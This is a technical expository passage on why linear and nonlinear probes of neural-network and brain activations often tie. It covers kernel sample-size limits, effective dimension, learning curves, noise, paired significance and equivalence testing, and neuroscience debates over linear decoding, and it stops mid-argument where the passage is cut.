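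Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, studied inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. Let ℓ be a whole number and δ a small positive number. They prove that if

d^(ℓ+δ) ≤ n ≤ d^(ℓ+1−δ)

then a rotation-invariant kernel method can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression, the standard version with a penalty on large functions, reaches this limit. Its squared test error approaches

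‖P₍>ℓ₎ f‖²

which is the average squared size of the part of the true function f with degree above ℓ. With n between d and d², ℓ is 1 and the method does no better than a linear probe. In 4,096 dimensions, this range runs from about 4,000 to 16.8 million examples. The product of two features has no linear part at all, so a kernel probe would predict an XOR label at about chance throughout that range.

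A rotation-invariant kernel can't favour one direction over another, so it gives all of the about d²/2 independent quadratic functions the same small weight. To learn one, the method needs enough examples to learn them all.

The theorem describes what happens as d grows, so d² gives the order of magnitude of the number of examples needed, not a sharp threshold. Ghorbani and colleagues report that their analysis already matches simulations at 100 dimensions.

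MLPs can also behave like kernel methods. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the theory of very wide networks, whose weights barely move from their random starting values during training. Training such a network is nearly equivalent to fitting a kernel method with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. The limit on polynomial degree therefore applies to these networks too, whatever their depth.

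A probe with 128 hidden units is too narrow for this theory to describe exactly. But if its hidden weights stay close to their starting values, for example because training is short or the learning rate is low, its narrowness further limits what it can fit. Ghorbani and colleagues also analysed networks of limited width in this regime. When the hidden units are far fewer than the dimensions, the network can fit only the linear part of the pattern, even with unlimited data.

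Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022), in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, looked at sample sizes proportional to d, where most probing datasets lie. They assume that:

- each input is a linear mixture of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, whose extreme values are not too common,
- no direction has a variance that grows without limit as d increases,
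- n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, and
- the kernel is a smooth function of the two vectors' lengths and their dot product.

Under these assumptions, kernel ridge regression makes the same prediction for a new example as linear ridge regression with suitably chosen penalties. Their predictions also match at every step of gradient descent.

To see why, consider the similarities between pairs of training examples. In 4,096 dimensions with equal variance, the dot product of two random vectors, divided by d, is typically around 1/64. Its square is around 1/4,096, so the curved part of the kernel contributes almost nothing to the similarity between different examples. It matters only when the kernel compares an example with itself. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues show that the matrix of similarities is therefore close to

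K ≈ c₀I + c₁J + c₂XXᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, J a matrix of ones, X the matrix of training inputs, and c₀, c₁ and c₂ constants that depend on the kernel. A linear method would use the same last term. The term c₀I has the same effect as increasing the ridge penalty from λ to λ + c₀, so what remains of the nonlinearity is a little extra regularisation.

Their last theorem covers the case where the true function is a random draw from a wide family of nonlinear functions, such as those computed by infinitely wide networks with random weights. In that case, when n is proportional to d, no method has a lower expected squared error than the best linear one. The population gap may be large, but every nonlinear probe has a shortfall at least as large, so better tuning would not make one beat the best linear probe.

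Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues treat this result partly as a warning about its assumptions, which many theoretical papers share. They also say the result doesn't cover networks whose number of hidden units stays fixed while n and d grow. Such networks can do much better than linear models, and most MLP probes are closer to them than to infinitely wide ones.

### Networks that learn the relevant directions

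An MLP can learn from fewer examples than the kernel limit if training aligns its hidden weights with the relevant features. Glasgow proved that this happens for an XOR label. The inputs are vectors of d random values, each −1 or 1, and the label is the product of two of them with the sign reversed. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learns the label from d examples times some power of log d, whereas the neural tangent kernel needs about d². The training is close to ordinary practice, with small random starting weights and stochastic gradient descent on both layers at once.

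In the first phase of training, each hidden unit's weights start out pointing in a random direction, and their component along any relevant direction is only about 1/√d of their length. The gradient strengthens that component in proportion to its current size, so it grows exponentially. But a gradient computed from m examples also contains random noise of about 1/√m in every direction, so the signal stands out only when m is at least about d. In the second phase, the units whose weights have aligned with the relevant directions also get larger output weights, which makes them grow even faster until they dominate the network.

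The logarithmic factor may be large in practice, because Glasgow's theorem doesn't specify its power. For d = 4,096, the natural logarithm is 8.3. Squaring it gives 69, which would mean about 283,000 examples. Raising it to the fourth power gives about 4,800, which would put the bound above d². The theorem also assumes fresh examples for every update, while a probe usually goes through the same small dataset many times.

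*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compares the known guarantees for learning XOR. Before Glasgow's work, the guarantees that required only about d examples assumed networks of infinite width or a width of around d^d, while those for stochastic gradient descent on networks of more realistic width required about d² examples. An MLP probe may well need fewer examples than these proofs require, but a researcher can't assume that about d will be enough.

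*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) proposes a way to predict which other patterns are hard. For features with values of −1 or 1, the method writes the pattern as a sum of products of features, then orders the products to introduce as few new features at a time as possible. The pattern's leap is the largest number of new features introduced in any step. The product x₁x₂ alone has a leap of 2, because it introduces both features at once. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ has a leap of 1, because the network can learn x₁ first and x₂ afterwards.

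They conjecture that a network needs about

d^max(leap − 1, 1)

fresh examples, and they prove a version of this for certain functions and a modified training procedure. A kernel method needs about d^D for a pattern of degree D, however its terms are arranged. For networks that reuse their examples, as probes do, they conjecture a lower requirement of about d^max(leap/2, 1).

Real properties may often have a low leap. Suppose a model stores the sentiment of English texts in feature x₂ and that of Hindi texts in feature x₃, while x₁ is 1 for English and −1 for Hindi. If the feature for the other language takes random values, the sentiment is

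½(x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃)

Logistic regression would weight x₂ and x₃ equally and guess when they disagree, so it would be 75% accurate. An MLP can get every example right. The leap is only 1, because the network can learn x₂ and x₃ from their linear terms and then needs one more feature. A kernel probe with fewer than about d² examples would learn only the linear part.

Patterns without such stepping stones quickly become impractical to learn as the number of features grows. In a k-way parity, the label depends on whether an even or odd number of k features are −1. XOR is the case k = 2. Kou and colleagues prove that a network can learn such a label in d dimensions from about d^(k−1) examples, which is nearly 17 million for three features and 4,096 dimensions. Even that result uses a hidden-unit function chosen to match k and an update that treats each input coordinate separately. Such an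 update helps when each feature has its own coordinate, which is seldom the case in model activations.

### Effective dimension

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, unlike points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. So d can be a poor guide to how many examples a probe needs.

Häberle and Bölcskei extend the counting theorem to data with low-dimensional structure, which is usually not in general position. They prove that, for data made up of several pieces, most labellings stop being linearly separable when the sample size reaches twice the number of dimensions spanned by the piece that spans the fewest. If 450 activation vectors lay in general position within a 200-dimensional subspace, fewer than 1% of their labellings would be linearly separable, so the training data could show that a linear probe was not enough.

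Real activations usually have at least a little variance outside any such subspace, so exact separation may still be possible. But it would require very large weights on the low-variance directions, which regularisation discourages.

Kernel methods also benefit from uneven variance. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues give d₀ of the directions a variance r² times that of the others and assume that the label depends only on those d₀ directions. In the limits on n, an effective dimension then takes the place of d:

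d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

If 64 of 4,096 dimensions have 100 times the variance of the rest, d/r² is about 41, so d_eff is 64. A kernel probe could then start to learn quadratic patterns from somewhat more than 64² = 4,096 examples instead of 16.8 million. If those 64 dimensions had only 10 times the variance of the rest, d_eff would be 410 and the probe would need about 168,000 examples.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of clothing with d = 784 pixels each. Kernel methods were about as accurate as a trained neural network, and both were more accurate than a linear model. If the pixels varied evenly in all directions, kernel methods should do no better than the linear model, because the number of images is only about a tenth of d². When the researchers added noise that made the variance more even, the kernel methods' accuracy fell quickly,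 while the trained network's fell much less.

Measurements on language models suggest that their activations are uneven too. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) uses the participation ratio,

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and d if every direction has an equal share. At the final layer of Pythia and Qwen models, it was 113, 23 and 31. If these numbers could stand in for d_eff, a few hundred to about 13,000 examples would be enough for a kernel probe to begin learning quadratic patterns.

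That substitution is rough. In the example with 64 high-variance directions, the participation ratio is 169, while d_eff is 64. A few directions with enormous variance can also lower the ratio even if they are unrelated to the label. The formula for d_eff holds only if the property lies in the high-variance directions, and *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* warns that variance does not reliably show what a model uses. If the property lies in low-variance directions, a kernel probe may need at least as many examples as the full dimension suggests.

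The number of examples needed can also differ between models of the same width. *DOTResize* (2025) counts how many directions hold 99% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 4,096 dimensions. In many early layers, the count is far lower for Mistral than for Llama. The same number of examples could therefore be enough to detect a curved pattern in one model and too few in the other.

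Uneven variance can also help an MLP. Glasgow mentions studies of XOR in which the distance between the clusters grows with d, and some of these settings require fewer examples. An MLP may be able to learn a feature that stands out strongly from the rest of the activations even when n is below d.

Researchers with little data can also reduce the dimension. If they keep only the first 20 principal components, a full quadratic probe has 210 quadratic weights, which 450 examples can estimate reasonably well, but the probe can't find anything outside those components. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, amplifies weak features but raises the effective dimension towards d.

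### Patterns within reach at each sample size

The table below assumes inputs with equal variance in every direction and features with values of −1 or 1. It omits logarithmic factors, and its entries for repeated passes rest on the conjecture of Abbe and colleagues. The first kind of nonlinear probe includes kernel probes, full quadratic probes and MLPs whose hidden weights barely move. The second is an MLP whose hidden layer learns the relevant directions. The table omits linear probes because they can't detect a product of features that the network hasn't already computed, regardless of sample size. When activations have uneven variance and the property lies in high-variance directions, the boundaries for the first kind depend on d_eff instead of d. With a d_eff of 100, for example, such a probe could begin to detect quadratic patterns at about 10,000 examples.

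| n/d | n for d = 4,096 | Kernel or full quadratic probe, or MLP with nearly fixed hidden weights | MLP that learns the relevant directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 4,096 | No nonlinear patterns | No nonlinear patterns |
| 1 to √d | 4,096 to 262,000 | No nonlinear patterns | XOR of two features, and patterns with a leap of 1 |
| √d to d | 262,000 to 16.8 million | No nonlinear patterns | Also three-way parity, with repeated passes |
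| d to d² | 16.8 million to 69 billion | Patterns of degree 2 | Also three-way parity in a single pass, and four-way parity with repeated passes |

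## Learning curves, noise and test-set size

Theory gives only orders of magnitude for the number of examples a nonlinear probe needs, and these depend on properties of the activations that researchers rarely know. A learning curve is a more direct check. Researchers train both probes on increasingly large subsets of their data and plot each probe's test score against the number of training examples. If the probes tie because there is too little data, the two curves should separate as the training set grows.

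### Digits, clothing and brain scans

In *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020) drew such curves for three kinds of images. The first two were handwritten digits and clothing, from standard machine-learning datasets with ten classes each. The third was brain scans of 9,300 people from UK Biobank, a medical study of about 500,000 volunteers. They divided these people into ten classes by sex and age to make the task resemble the other two.

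The researchers compared three linear methods, three kernel methods and several deep networks, using 100 to 8,000 training examples. At each size, they retuned the main settings and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits, with 650 test examples in each. The table shows accuracy in percent, with logistic regression first and an RBF kernel method second.

| Data | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 8,000 examples |
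|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 71.6 / 72.6 | 86.3 / 88.2 | 89.8 / 93.9 |
| Clothing | 69.3 / 69.5 | 79.6 / 80.6 | 83.9 / 86.4 |
| Brain structure | 26.0 / 24.9 | 31.8 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 37.4 |

On the digits, linear and kernel methods were indistinguishable at small sample sizes. They separated at about 1,000 images, and beyond that even the worst kernel method beat the best linear one. On clothing, the same separation appeared at about 4,000 images. A researcher with 500 pictures of clothing would have found no difference between the methods and might have concluded that the classes had no useful nonlinear structure.

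On the brain scans, the linear, kernel and deep methods scored about the same up to 8,000 people, and all of them kept improving as the sample grew. Logistic regression gained 5.8 points between 100 and 1,000 people and another 5.0 between 1,000 and 8,000. On the digits, its gains over the same ranges fell from 14.7 points to 3.5. The methods also tied on scans of brain activity, and when they predicted only sex, only age, or a harder target such as household income.

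Schulz and colleagues had some evidence that their nonlinear methods worked, because their convolutional networks beat the other methods at classifying digits and clothing and at detecting cancer in tissue images. But they could not tell whether the brain scans contain little useful nonlinear structure, whether that structure takes more data to learn, or whether their methods were poorly suited to finding it.

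A linear method that still improves with more data has not reached its best score, and a more flexible method is probably even further from its best. A tie between the two while both are still improving with more data is therefore weak evidence that the population gap is small.

The brain-scan results above even show a slight trend. The kernel method starts 1.1 points behind, then leads by 0.3 and finally by 0.7. This may be noise, because the scores varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 2 points. But that figure overstates the uncertainty about the difference, since all the methods used the same splits and an easy test set raises every score. The standard deviation of the difference between two methods would have been more informative.

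### The same brains with different features

A tie can also depend on what researchers do to the data before training. Schulz and colleagues mostly used brain data in the form of summary features, selected points or single slices. In *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained deep networks on whole three-dimensional maps of grey matter from 12,314 people in the same study. With 10,000 training examples, the networks were 58.2% accurate at the ten-class task. The best of six linear and kernel methods, which received compressed versions of the maps, reached 51.2%.

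This doesn't show that the kernel methods missed something in the compressed maps. Abrol and colleagues tried three ways of compressing the maps, and a linear method was the best of the six for two of them. When they gave the six methods a deep network's features, all six did about as well as the network. The useful structure was nonlinear in the full scans and largely linear in the network's features, and the compression had apparently lost some of it. Researchers who keep only a few principal components of a model's activations might find that linear and nonlinear probes tie for the same reason.

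One of the original ties resulted from a coding error. Schulz and colleagues also reported that a network applied to whole scans predicted age as well as a linear model, with an R² of 0.61 for both. R² is one minus the squared prediction error divided by the variation in the true values. Abrol and colleagues found that the code had swapped the true and predicted ages, so it divided by the variation in the predictions instead. This lowered the network's score. After they corrected the error, the network did better than standard methods.

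### Plateaus that are not the limit

A tie is stronger evidence if both curves have levelled off, but it can be hard to tell when a curve has levelled off for good. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations written by four language models. Some probes had to detect high-stakes situations, others harmful replies, and others whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Most experiments used activations from Gemma-3-27B. The probes gave each token a linear score and took a weighted average of the scores.

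Checkervarty counted a curve as saturated once no further doubling of the data raised AUROC by more than 0.01. When the prompts to the generating models described the kinds of conversation in the test data, the high-stakes probes saturated at 110 to 170 conversations and the harmfulness probes at 110 to 350. Of the four instruction probes, two saturated at 350 and two were still improving at 590.

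To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

where A(n) is the AUROC after training on n conversations, L the starting level, U the level the curve approaches, and k its steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of conversations at which the probe has made half of its total gain. Its median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instructions.

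When the training and test conversations were of the same kind, instructions were no harder to learn than the other two concepts, and the median half-gain size was 7 to 11 for all three. But when a probe trained on one kind was tested on the others, its AUROC was only 0.80 for instructions, compared with 0.98 for high-stakes situations, so an instruction probe has to learn each kind almost separately. The number of training examples is therefore a poor measure of whether a probe has enough data, since a few hundred examples of one kind may be less useful than a hundred spread over several kinds.

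The instruction curves also include a misleading plateau. With conversations written by the model Nemotron-3-Ultra, AUROC was 0.602 at 80 conversations, 0.616 at 110 and 0.619 at 170. It then rose to 0.680 at 350 and 0.710 at 590. Anyone who stopped at 170 would have thought that more conversations would not help. Even 0.710 was far from the limit, because the same type of probe reached 0.98 when Checkervarty trained it on real examples from the test distributions.

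Checkervarty did not train any MLP probes, so these curves do not show how much data a nonlinear probe would need. They do show that a linear probe in a comparison on a few hundred examples can still be far from its best performance. A nonlinear probe's curve can be even more misleading, since a kernel probe may stay at chance on an XOR label until the dataset is very large.

### Why noise straightens a boundary

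Brain scans are much noisier than pictures of digits, so Schulz and colleagues tested whether noise alone could make nonlinear methods do no better than linear ones. They reduced each digit image to its eight leading principal components, where the nonlinear methods had their largest advantage, and added Gaussian noise to each component. As they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 5, the advantage of the kernel methods shrank until it disappeared. The learning curves also stopped levelling off, so the results for noisy digits resembled those for brain scans.

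An example with one activation shows how this happens. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the activation is 0 for every member of class A, −1 for half of class B and 3 for the other half. A nonlinear probe can classify everything correctly with two cut-offs, while a linear probe gets 75% right. The next table shows the effect of adding Gaussian noise to the activation.

| Standard deviation of noise | Best possible accuracy | Best linear accuracy | Population gap |
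|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| 1 | 75.2% | 70.4% | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 57.2% | 57.1% | 0.1 points |

At a standard deviation of 3, the best classifier still has two cut-offs, but the lower one has moved to about −6.4. Hardly any examples fall there, so removing that cut-off barely reduces accuracy.

The same thing happens in higher dimensions. Suppose that both classes consist of several clusters, and that the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds at a point h are

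log-odds = (μ₁ − μ₀) · h / σ² + constant + curved terms

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. When the noise is strong, the typical size of h grows in proportion to σ. The linear term then shrinks like 1/σ, while the constant and the curved terms shrink at least as fast as 1/σ². With enough noise, only the linear term matters, and the best boundary is nearly straight. Schulz and colleagues illustrate this with five clusters in a plane, where the best boundary changes from a U shape to a line as σ passes 2.

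The argument requires the class means to differ. For a balanced XOR label they are equal, so the linear term is zero and the boundary keeps its shape at any noise level. But noise still makes the label harder to predict. If it limits a probe to 60% accuracy on each of the two features, and the errors are independent, the probe gets their XOR right only 52% of the time.

When noise causes a tie, no probe can do much better than a linear one on the noisy data, but a nonlinear probe might still do better on the underlying signal. This matters less for language models than for brains, because researchers can record a model's activations almost exactly, without a scanner. Noise can still come from other features that share the same dimensions, or from wrong labels. For example, if random errors flip 10% of the test labels, a 5-point gap in accuracy shrinks to 4 points.

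In *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models*, Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2023) found that linear models predict resting brain activity at least as well as nonlinear ones, although individual neurons behave nonlinearly. They then used simulations to study noise and small samples separately, generating pairs of signals with a known curved relationship, y = tanh(x). Noise as strong as the signal hid the curve completely. With no noise and about 1,000 data points, their best nonlinear method could not beat a linear one when the input had about 40 or more dimensions.

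When Nozari and colleagues averaged about five or more independent pairs, the relationship between the averages also became practically linear. Averaging activations over many tokens before training a probe might make some relationships more linear in the same way.

One of their ties is unusually strong evidence because it doesn't depend on whether a particular nonlinear model trained properly. For the scans, they also predicted one brain region's activity from another's. With so few variables, they could estimate the best predictor of any form directly from the data, and a linear model did just as well. Nobody can estimate the best predictor this way with thousands of activations.

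### Testing two probes on the same items

More training data does not help if the test set is too small to show a difference. Two probes usually agree on most test items, and those items don't show which probe is more accurate. Let b be the number of items that only the linear probe gets right, and c the number that only the MLP gets right. On n test items, the MLP's lead in accuracy is (c − b)/n.

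McNemar's test compares b with c. If the probes are equally accurate, each of these b + c items is as likely to favour one probe as the other. The statistic

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

then exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so researchers treat a larger value as evidence of a real difference. When the difference is small, its 95% confidence interval is roughly

(c − b)/n ± 1.96 √(D/n)

where D is the share of items that only one of the probes gets right.

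Kavuri and colleagues' misconception experiment used each of its 565 examples as a test item once. Suppose that exactly one of the two probes was right on 20% of them, or 113 items. The interval is then about 3.7 percentage points either side of the measured difference, and one probe would have to be right on at least 67 of those 113 items for the difference to be significant. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two accuracies as independent would widen the interval to about 5.8 points either side. Even 3.7 points is too small, because some examples come from the same question and so are not independent.

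Before an experiment, researchers can work out how many items they need. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. For 80% power to detect a difference δ at the usual 5% level, the number of test items is about

n = 7.85 D / δ²

| Difference in accuracy | Only one probe right on 10% of items | Only one probe right on 20% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 |
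| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many test items. In many of the ties between linear and nonlinear probes in the literature, the two differ by a point or two on a test set of a few hundred items, which is too small to detect a gap of that size.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured statistical power for a comparison of real probes on BERT activations, logistic regression against an MLP with 20 hidden units. To estimate power, they trained the probes from several random seeds, repeatedly sampled test items, and counted how often McNemar's test was significant.

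In one task, the probes had to predict which of six length classes a sentence belonged to. The MLP was better by about 3 points, but the comparison had enough power only with 3,072 or more test sentences. The next smaller test set had 768, so a researcher who used it could easily have reported a tie despite the real difference. These figures fit the table above, which gives 1,740 items as the number needed to detect a 3-point difference when exactly one of the two probes is right on 20% of items.

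In another task, the probes had to detect whether two words in a sentence had been swapped. Zhu and colleagues could not distinguish the probes even with 65,536 training sentences and 16,384 test sentences, and concluded that the comparison "collapses", meaning that there is no real difference to find. But the average absolute difference in accuracy was still 1.3 points. If one probe had led by that much in every run, about 9,300 test items should have been enough to distinguish them, assuming again that exactly one of the two probes was right on 20% of the items. The lead probably varied from seed to seed, in which case training was the main source of uncertainty and more test items would not have removed it.

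McNemar's test compares two particular trained probes. To compare logistic regression with MLPs in general, researchers also need to repeat the training with different seeds and different samples of the training data.

### Showing that two probes are equivalent

A small enough test set will nearly always produce a non-significant result, even when one probe is more accurate than the other. An equivalence test requires evidence that the probes are tied. Before seeing the results, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider negligible. They conclude that the probes are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside that margin. The interval is usually 90%, because this amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

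If a test set has 565 items and exactly one of the two probes is right on 20% of them, the 90% interval extends about 3.1 points either side of the measured difference in accuracy. Researchers could not claim equivalence within 2 points even if the two probes had the same accuracy on these items. To have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 2 points when the probes are equally accurate, they would need about 4,300 items, or about 17,100 for a margin of 1 point.

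The claim that an MLP adds nothing depends only on the upper end of the interval, because a much lower MLP score would just mean that the MLP was badly trained. Testing only whether the MLP's lead is smaller than 2 points takes about 3,100 items.

The equivalence margin needs a justification, such as being the smallest gain that would change how researchers use the probe or interpret the model. Choosing it after seeing the results invalidates the test. An equivalence test covers only the probes that were trained, so even a million test items would not reveal that the MLP had too few hidden units or too few training examples.

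### One set of results, two readings

In the medical question-answering study by Mishra and colleagues, the conclusion depended heavily on the method of comparison. They treated the MLP's average lead of 0.037 AUROC as a tie because the confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions.

Each condition combined one of four models with one of four writing styles. When Mishra and colleagues averaged over the models in an earlier version of their evaluation, the MLP led in every style, by 0.027 on textbook prose, 0.011 on patients' language, 0.039 on clinical notes and 0.015 on colloquial text. Together, the results look like a small and fairly consistent gain for the MLP, although they look like a tie when taken one condition at a time.

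Requiring that the intervals not overlap is a very strict test. With intervals about 0.12 wide, as on textbook prose, the MLP would have needed a lead of about 0.12. An interval computed directly for the difference in scores would have been narrower, because both probes were tested on the same statements. For example, if their scores had a correlation of 0.8 across resampled test sets, a lead of about 0.038 would have been significant in a single condition.

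All 16 conditions used the same 100 medical facts, so it would also be wrong to count them as independent experiments. A better analysis would resample the facts, recalculate the average lead over all 16 conditions each time, and report an interval for that average. Mishra and colleagues released their data and code, so other researchers could do this.

Even a clearly significant gain might not come from nonlinear information. The MLP's largest lead was on clinical notes, where logistic regression did poorly. A simpler linear probe, which uses the difference between the two class means as its weights, beat logistic regression there by 0.070. The MLP may therefore have led by so much because logistic regression was badly fitted.

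Other details of the experiment put the MLP at a disadvantage. Mishra and colleagues evaluated it at the layer where the linear probe had done best on textbook prose. They also had only 800 training statements for activations with 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions, and they set aside a tenth of those statements to decide when to stop training the MLP. With more data and a layer chosen to suit it, the MLP might have beaten the linear probe by more.

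## Linear decoding and representation in neuroscience

Neuroscientists train classifiers on recorded brain activity, and *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea of probing to this work. Many neuroscientists use only linear classifiers because they see them as a rough model of how one part of the brain reads the activity of another. This reason for using linear classifiers does not depend on how well nonlinear ones do.

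### What a neuron can read in one step

The argument goes like this:

1. A neuron roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold.
2. It can therefore pick up anything that a weighted sum of its inputs reveals, with no further processing in between.
3. Information that is available in this way is explicitly represented.
4. A linear classifier also computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, so a brain region explicitly represents whatever such a classifier can decode from it.

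Step 3 is close to a definition of "explicit". Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, quote several neuroscientists who use the word this way.

The definition concerns the format of information, not the amount. The cells that carry signals out of the retina hold all the visual information the brain has to work with, and later processing can lose some of it but can't add any. Yet no weighted sum of those cells' activity could reliably tell cats from dogs, because the same cat produces a different pattern whenever it moves or turns. DiCarlo and Cox argued in 2007 that the visual system has to untangle these patterns. The views of one object form a curved surface in the space of possible neural activity, and in the retina the surfaces of different objects wind around each other. Later stages flatten and separate the surfaces until a flat boundary can divide one object from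 the rest. Ritchie and colleagues quote DiCarlo and Cox as saying that the problem is usually that the information is "badly formatted".

This is also why many neuroscientists distrust nonlinear classifiers. Kamitani and Tong, who decoded the orientation of lines from human visual cortex in 2005, warned that a nonlinear method's results may reflect the tuning of the algorithm rather than the brain's. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) added that a powerful enough nonlinear classifier could decode almost any feature from information that a region holds only implicitly. In *Functional coordinates*, Poskanzer and Anzellotti (2022) imagine a researcher with noiseless recordings of every neuron in early visual cortex and an unrestricted decoder. The researcher should be able to recognise objects from any angle, since the rest of the brain does so with the same input. But the decoder probably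 computed the angle-independent representation itself, so its success would not show that early visual cortex has one.

Unlike the usual inference from a tie, the argument for linear readout depends on how well the linear classifier does by itself. If it decodes a property well, steps 1 to 4 apply even if a nonlinear classifier scores much higher. The higher score would mean only that the region holds further information in a less accessible format. If both classifiers score just above chance, the tie doesn't make the property any more explicit.

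Step 1 is a simplification. Poskanzer and Anzellotti note that neurons combine their inputs nonlinearly within their dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other neurons. A single neuron may therefore be able to extract more information than a linear classifier can.

Some evidence also suggests that the brain as a whole decodes nonlinearly. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* analyses recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of two monkeys as they judged whether the orientation of a striped pattern came from a narrow or a wide range. This task resembles the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with equal means and different spreads, where a good decision needs two cut-offs. The V1 neurons carried both linear and nonlinear information about the answer, and the analysis found evidence of nonlinear decoding in the monkeys' choices. This suggests that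 information can guide behaviour without being linearly decodable in the area where researchers record it. It doesn't show that any single neuron did the nonlinear step, because many stages of processing lie between V1 and a choice.

### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues dispute the last step of the argument. They use the term "decoder's dictum" for the claim that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence that those patterns represent it. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, likewise require that the information be in a format that other parts of the brain can read, and that those parts use it.

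Ritchie and colleagues object that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning they will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. They don't dispute that such classifiers are biologically plausible.

Their main example is the orientation of lines, which V1 certainly represents. Much of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A typical voxel is more than 2 mm wide, while the columns of neurons that encode orientation in human V1 have a scale of about 2 mm, so voxels should be too coarse to distinguish them. Yet linear classifiers decode orientation from V1 very well. Perhaps each voxel happens to contain slightly more neurons for some orientations than for others. But the classifiers may instead use large-scale biases in how V1 maps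 the visual field, or activity that comes from the edges of the image. In those cases, they would decode orientation from something other than the code the brain uses.

Decoding accuracy can also be misleading about which brain area represents a feature. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion at all.

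Failure to decode a feature is also unreliable evidence about whether a brain area represents it. Researchers could decode the angle of a face from fMRI of the face-sensitive areas of the macaque brain. They could not decode whose face it was from fMRI of the anterior face areas, even though recordings from single neurons show that those areas strongly represent identity.

Adding a nonlinear classifier would not expose such problems. If orientation decoding depends on the edges of the image, a nonlinear classifier can use the edges too, and the linear and nonlinear classifiers may well be equally accurate.

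Ritchie and colleagues answer the objection that no careful scientist believes the dictum with six examples from experiments and reviews, several of them by researchers who developed the methods. The motion result counts against a narrower version of the dictum, restricted to the areas where decoding works best, because for motion that area would be V1.

Linking decoding to behaviour is more promising. In a 2007 experiment, people in a scanner judged the shapes of objects. Researchers could decode shape from both the early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area. In the later area, they could do so only when people answered correctly. In the early areas, decoding worked equally well on correct and incorrect trials. This suggests that only the information in the later area affected the answers.

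Ritchie and colleagues think that even this is not enough, because an area can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without being the source of that information. They want a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the structure of the neural activity. For example, signal detection theory treats a decision as a comparison of evidence with a boundary, and an extension of the theory predicts faster responses when the evidence is further from the boundary. Consistent with this, two studies found that people categorised an object faster when its neural pattern was further from the boundary of a linear classifier.

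Their verdict that the dictum is "false" is a little strong, since they accept that decoding can support a claim about representation when other evidence agrees. How much support it adds depends on how often classifiers succeed on properties that the brain doesn't represent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linear classifier succeeds on 95% of the properties a region represents and on 80% of those it doesn't. If half of all the properties tested are represented, a success raises the probability of representation only from 50% to 54%. The next question for artificial networks is therefore how often linear probes succeed on properties the network doesn't represent, which can be very often when activations are high-dimensional.

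### The same information in two formats

*The neural mechanisms involved in finding objects and switching between targets* (Rust, 2013) summarises an experiment by Marino Pagan, Nicole Rust and colleagues in which comparing decoders was informative. Macaques looked for a target image in a sequence of distractors, and the target changed between blocks of trials. The researchers recorded neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing, and in the perirhinal cortex, which gets its main input from IT. To do the task, the brain has to combine what the monkey is looking at with what it is looking for.

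A linear decoder cannot do this if neurons merely add the two together. Suppose there are four images, and every neuron's response is one number that depends on the image in view plus another that depends on the target. Any weighted sum of such neurons has the same form,

score = f(image in view) + g(target)

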